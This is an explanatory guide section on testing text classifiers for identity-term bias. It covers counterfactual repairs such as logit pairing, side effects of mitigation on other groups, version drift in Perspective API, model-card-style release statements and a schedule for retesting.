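A passed test can still support a limited claim. No finite number of crash tests shows that a car is safe in every accident, yet buyers are better off with crash tests than without them. If the phone maker can show that the average gap between "deaf" and "hearing" is below 0.02 in a described kind of text, it has ruled out a particular harm of a particular size, and an outsider with access to the model can check the result. Limited tests also find faults. Wang and Song's test covered only seven groups but revealed a gap that an accuracy above 0.95 had hidden.

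A limited claim can still mislead if readers take it for a general one, or if the developer stops testing. Kearns and Roth call it "obviously impossible" to anticipate every use of a service. In their example, new imaging equipment hums on a hospital floor. If no test recording included that noise, transcription could get worse there, and more so for some accents than others. They therefore regard testing as never finished and welcome bias bounties, competitions in which outsiders look for groups that a model serves badly. The phone maker could run a small one by paying customers for each new sentence pair they find that exceeds its threshold.

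### Repairs that fit the test

Passing a test is weak evidence for even a limited claim if the developer has fitted the model to that test. The crudest way to do this is to fix the known examples by adding a rule that ignores certain words, as Google seems to have done after 2017.

Training on the tested terms is a subtler way to get the same result. Garg and colleagues tried three repairs on a toxicity classifier that they had trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments:

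- *Blindness* replaces every listed identity term with one placeholder. The model can tell that a text names a group, but not which one.
- *Counterfactual augmentation* adds copies of the training comments with other identity terms and the same labels.
- *Counterfactual logit pairing* penalises the model during training when a comment and its swapped copy get different scores.

The formula for logit pairing is

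training loss = usual loss + λ × average of |g(x) − g(x′)|

where g is the model's score before its conversion into a probability, x is a comment and x′ is the same comment with another identity term. A higher λ makes the penalty stronger.

The researchers used 35 terms for the repairs and withheld 12. The next table gives the mean unsigned gap on harmless comments of up to ten words, averaged over ten training runs:

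| Repair | 35 terms used in training | 12 withheld terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

With λ = 5, logit pairing removed 99% of the gap for the 35 terms used in training but only 16% of the gap for the withheld ones. A developer who tested only the training terms would therefore report that the gap was almost gone. Garg and colleagues conclude that logit pairing generalises better than blindness. That is true of these figures, but the benefit is small and doesn't grow steadily with λ, so part of it may be chance.

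Speech recognition has a similar problem. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes training with artificially accented speech that improved recognition only for the accents the developers had added. For one model, errors on some accents increased.

The scores for single sentences show what else a small gap can hide:

| Sentence | No repair | Blindness | Logit pairing, λ = 5 |
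|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Blindness closed the gap between the scores for "gay" and "straight", but the model now labels both sentences toxic at a cut-off of 0.5. "Christian" was one of the withheld terms, and the gap between its score and the score for "Muslim" grew from 0.42 to 0.45. Logit pairing did far better on all four sentences, including the one with "Christian".

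AUC, the usual accuracy measure, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every version of the model, but the repaired version with λ = 5 was worse at recognising toxic comments that mention an identity group. It missed 83 that the original had recognised, and recognised only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, the toxicity depended on which group the comment named, so a model that disregards the group was likely to miss it. The other 56 need another explanation. A sentiment model repaired in this way might fail to recognise some complaints or praise when the text mentions a group.

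In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reduced a related bias in models that write text. GPT-2, an early language model, tended to continue "My friend is a baker, and we" more positively than the same opening with "accountant". The researchers trained two models of their own with a penalty for such differences. One version of the penalty compared the model's internal numbers for the two openings, and the other compared only what a sentiment classifier extracted from those numbers.

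Both versions reduced the bias. When people rated continuations about a designer and an accountant, the sentiment penalty cut the distance between the two sets of ratings from 0.333 to 0.056, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the continuations also became less relevant to the opening. At the strongest setting of the sentiment penalty, the share close in meaning to the opening fell from 17.9% to 8.4% in the model trained on news, and the share that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to 2.4%. Perplexity was 17.9 before and after, so it didn't reflect this loss. The evaluation used sentence openings that were not part of the training, but the occupations, countries and names were the same, so the main results don't show whether the method works for other terms.

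In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) retrained a Dutch classifier on comments with swapped group terms, which they generated using four methods. They then put 85 terms into 34 short phrases, such as the Dutch for "hug [term]" and "destroy [term]". The average gap fell from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the method. On harmless phrases it fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less, but on toxic phrases it rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. Skin colour was an exception, as its gap on toxic phrases shrank with all four methods.

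Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise to the training data. Another possible cause is that retraining made the classifier label fewer texts as offensive. In their tests on a separate set of real posts, the original classifier recognised 91% of the offensive ones and the retrained versions only 80% or 81%. Such a change reduces mistakes on harmless phrases, but it can also make the classifier miss toxic phrases for some groups and not for others. This is a reason for the phone maker to report the gaps for praise and for complaints separately after a repair.

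### Side effects on other groups

Trying to fix a model's bias against one group can worsen its results for another. Wang and Song tried to close the gap for women by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The gap remained, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and after it was added, one of the models missed more of the hateful sentences about them.

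Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects in 160 experiments. They combined ten language models of one to seven billion parameters with four repair methods and four kinds of bias (gender, race, religion and profession). Each experiment targeted one kind of bias and measured all four. The score for the targeted kind improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments, while 31.5% of the scores for the other kinds got significantly worse. The score combines a model's preference for stereotypes with its ability to tell a sensible sentence from an unrelated one, so some of the decline may be damage to the model's general ability rather than additional bias.

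Overall scores can also hide side effects. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to reduce gender bias, then tested them on nine characteristics with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Half the questions leave out the information needed to answer them. One mentions a male and a female teacher and asks which is good at the job, and the correct choice is "not answerable". Across all questions, results improved for most characteristics. But on the questions without enough information, all three models did significantly worse on physical appearance, and results for sexual orientation and disability also declined.

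None of these experiments measured a sentiment model's score gaps, so their percentages don't apply to the phone maker. It still faces the same risk, because a repair changes parts of the model that other terms share. The company should test all 20 terms again, including the withheld ones, after a repair for "deaf" or a change of prompt. Once the developers have used a withheld term to improve the model, it should be counted as a training term and the company needs a new withheld term to replace it.

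### A pass belongs to one version

A model can also change without any action by the company that uses it. Perspective API is the best-documented case. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 evaluated Perspective itself and 18 were critiques. The other 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 50 to study online discussions, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to rate what language models write. Perspective's unannounced updates could change the findings of those 140 papers.

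Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They did the rescoring in which about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to harmless, nearly half of those Perspective had previously labelled toxic. They also rescored texts by the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 of the models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. An older OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd, although its output was unchanged.

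Hartmann and colleagues also describe a danger in how developers used Perspective, both to filter training text and to grade the models trained on that text. If Perspective wrongly scored a group's language as toxic, the filter removed that language from the training data, and grading the model with the same tool couldn't reveal the loss. Huang and colleagues faced a similar risk because they used Google's sentiment service to label their training data, so they also measured the results with two other sentiment classifiers. A developer who uses one classifier to repair a model should likewise check the repair with another, or with human readers.

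Nobody will be able to repeat a test of Perspective after it shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, offers no help with moving to another tool, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores record its past behaviour, but researchers can't use them to look up the score of a new counterfactual pair. Hartmann and colleagues ask for future tools to have fixed versions that researchers can cite. OpenAI's moderation service doesn't offer this, because users call it by a name ending in "latest" and the model behind the name may change.

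A pass applies to one version of the model on one date. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a control set, a fixed collection of texts, at intervals. If those scores change, the tester needs to rerun all earlier tests. The phone maker could score 200 fixed sentences every week, including several with each of its 20 terms, since an update might affect only the rare terms.

### Wording the release statement

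*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) introduced a format for reporting such results. A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses, gives results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, and explains why those groups and figures were chosen. One of the paper's two example cards covers a toxicity classifier. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes similar cards for whole services. It calls the results on them "just a starting point" and advises customers to test periodically on their own data.

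A weak release statement might read:

> We tested our sentiment model thoroughly for bias, and it treats all customers fairly.

It names no version, group or figure, so no finding could clearly contradict it. It also speaks of customers, although the test concerned the people whom customers mention. With invented results, a defensible statement could look like this:

> On 1 December 2026 we tested version 4.2 of our sentiment model, with the settings we use for customers' mail. The test covers 20 English terms for religion, age, disability, gender and sexual orientation, four of which were new to the people who trained the model. We compared each term with the default term of its category, such as "deaf" with "hearing", in 2,400 pairs of template sentences and 200 pairs based on real messages. Before the test, we set the largest acceptable average gap at 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. All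 15 comparisons passed. The largest gap in the templates was −0.012, for "deaf" (90% interval −0.017 to −0.007), and the largest in the messages was −0.009, for "Sikh" (−0.018 to 0.000). In 1.8% of the template pairs, the writer would get a thank-you letter with "hearing" but not with "deaf". With 95% confidence, the true share is below our limit of 3%. One known failure is that the model scores "wheelchair-bound" 0.04 lower than "wheelchair user", so our staff read messages with either term themselves. We have not tested other languages or whether the model is equally accurate for all writers. The appendix lists all terms, formulas and results, including the gaps from sentences that name no group.

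The statement's version and date let a reader tell whether the result still applies. The intervals show how far off the estimates could be because of sampling. The known failure tells customers and staff where to be careful, and disclosing it makes the rest of the statement more credible. If an outsider finds a gap of −0.05 for "deaf" in similar sentences, the statement is wrong and the company has to respond. The same gap for "Zoroastrian" would give the company a new term to test but would not make the statement false.

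### When to test again

The statement expires when something it depends on changes. For the phone maker, the triggers could be these:

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model version arrives, or scores in the control set shift | Repeat the whole test |
| The company changes the prompt, the settings or the software that prepares the messages | Repeat the whole test |
| A developer repairs a gap, even for one term | Repeat the whole test with newly withheld terms |
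| The decision cut-off or the use of the score changes | Recalculate the bias threshold and the label flips from the stored scores |
| The company enters a new market or attracts a different kind of customer | Revise the list of terms and collect new real messages |
| A customer or an outside tester reports a gap | Write new pairs around the reported sentence and add its term to the list |
| A year passes without any of these | Test a fresh sample of real mail, because customers' language changes |

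The company should keep the old statements and raw scores after each new test. If a customer complains in June about a letter from March, the staff need to know which version of the model read the message and which of that version's failures the company knew about at the time.
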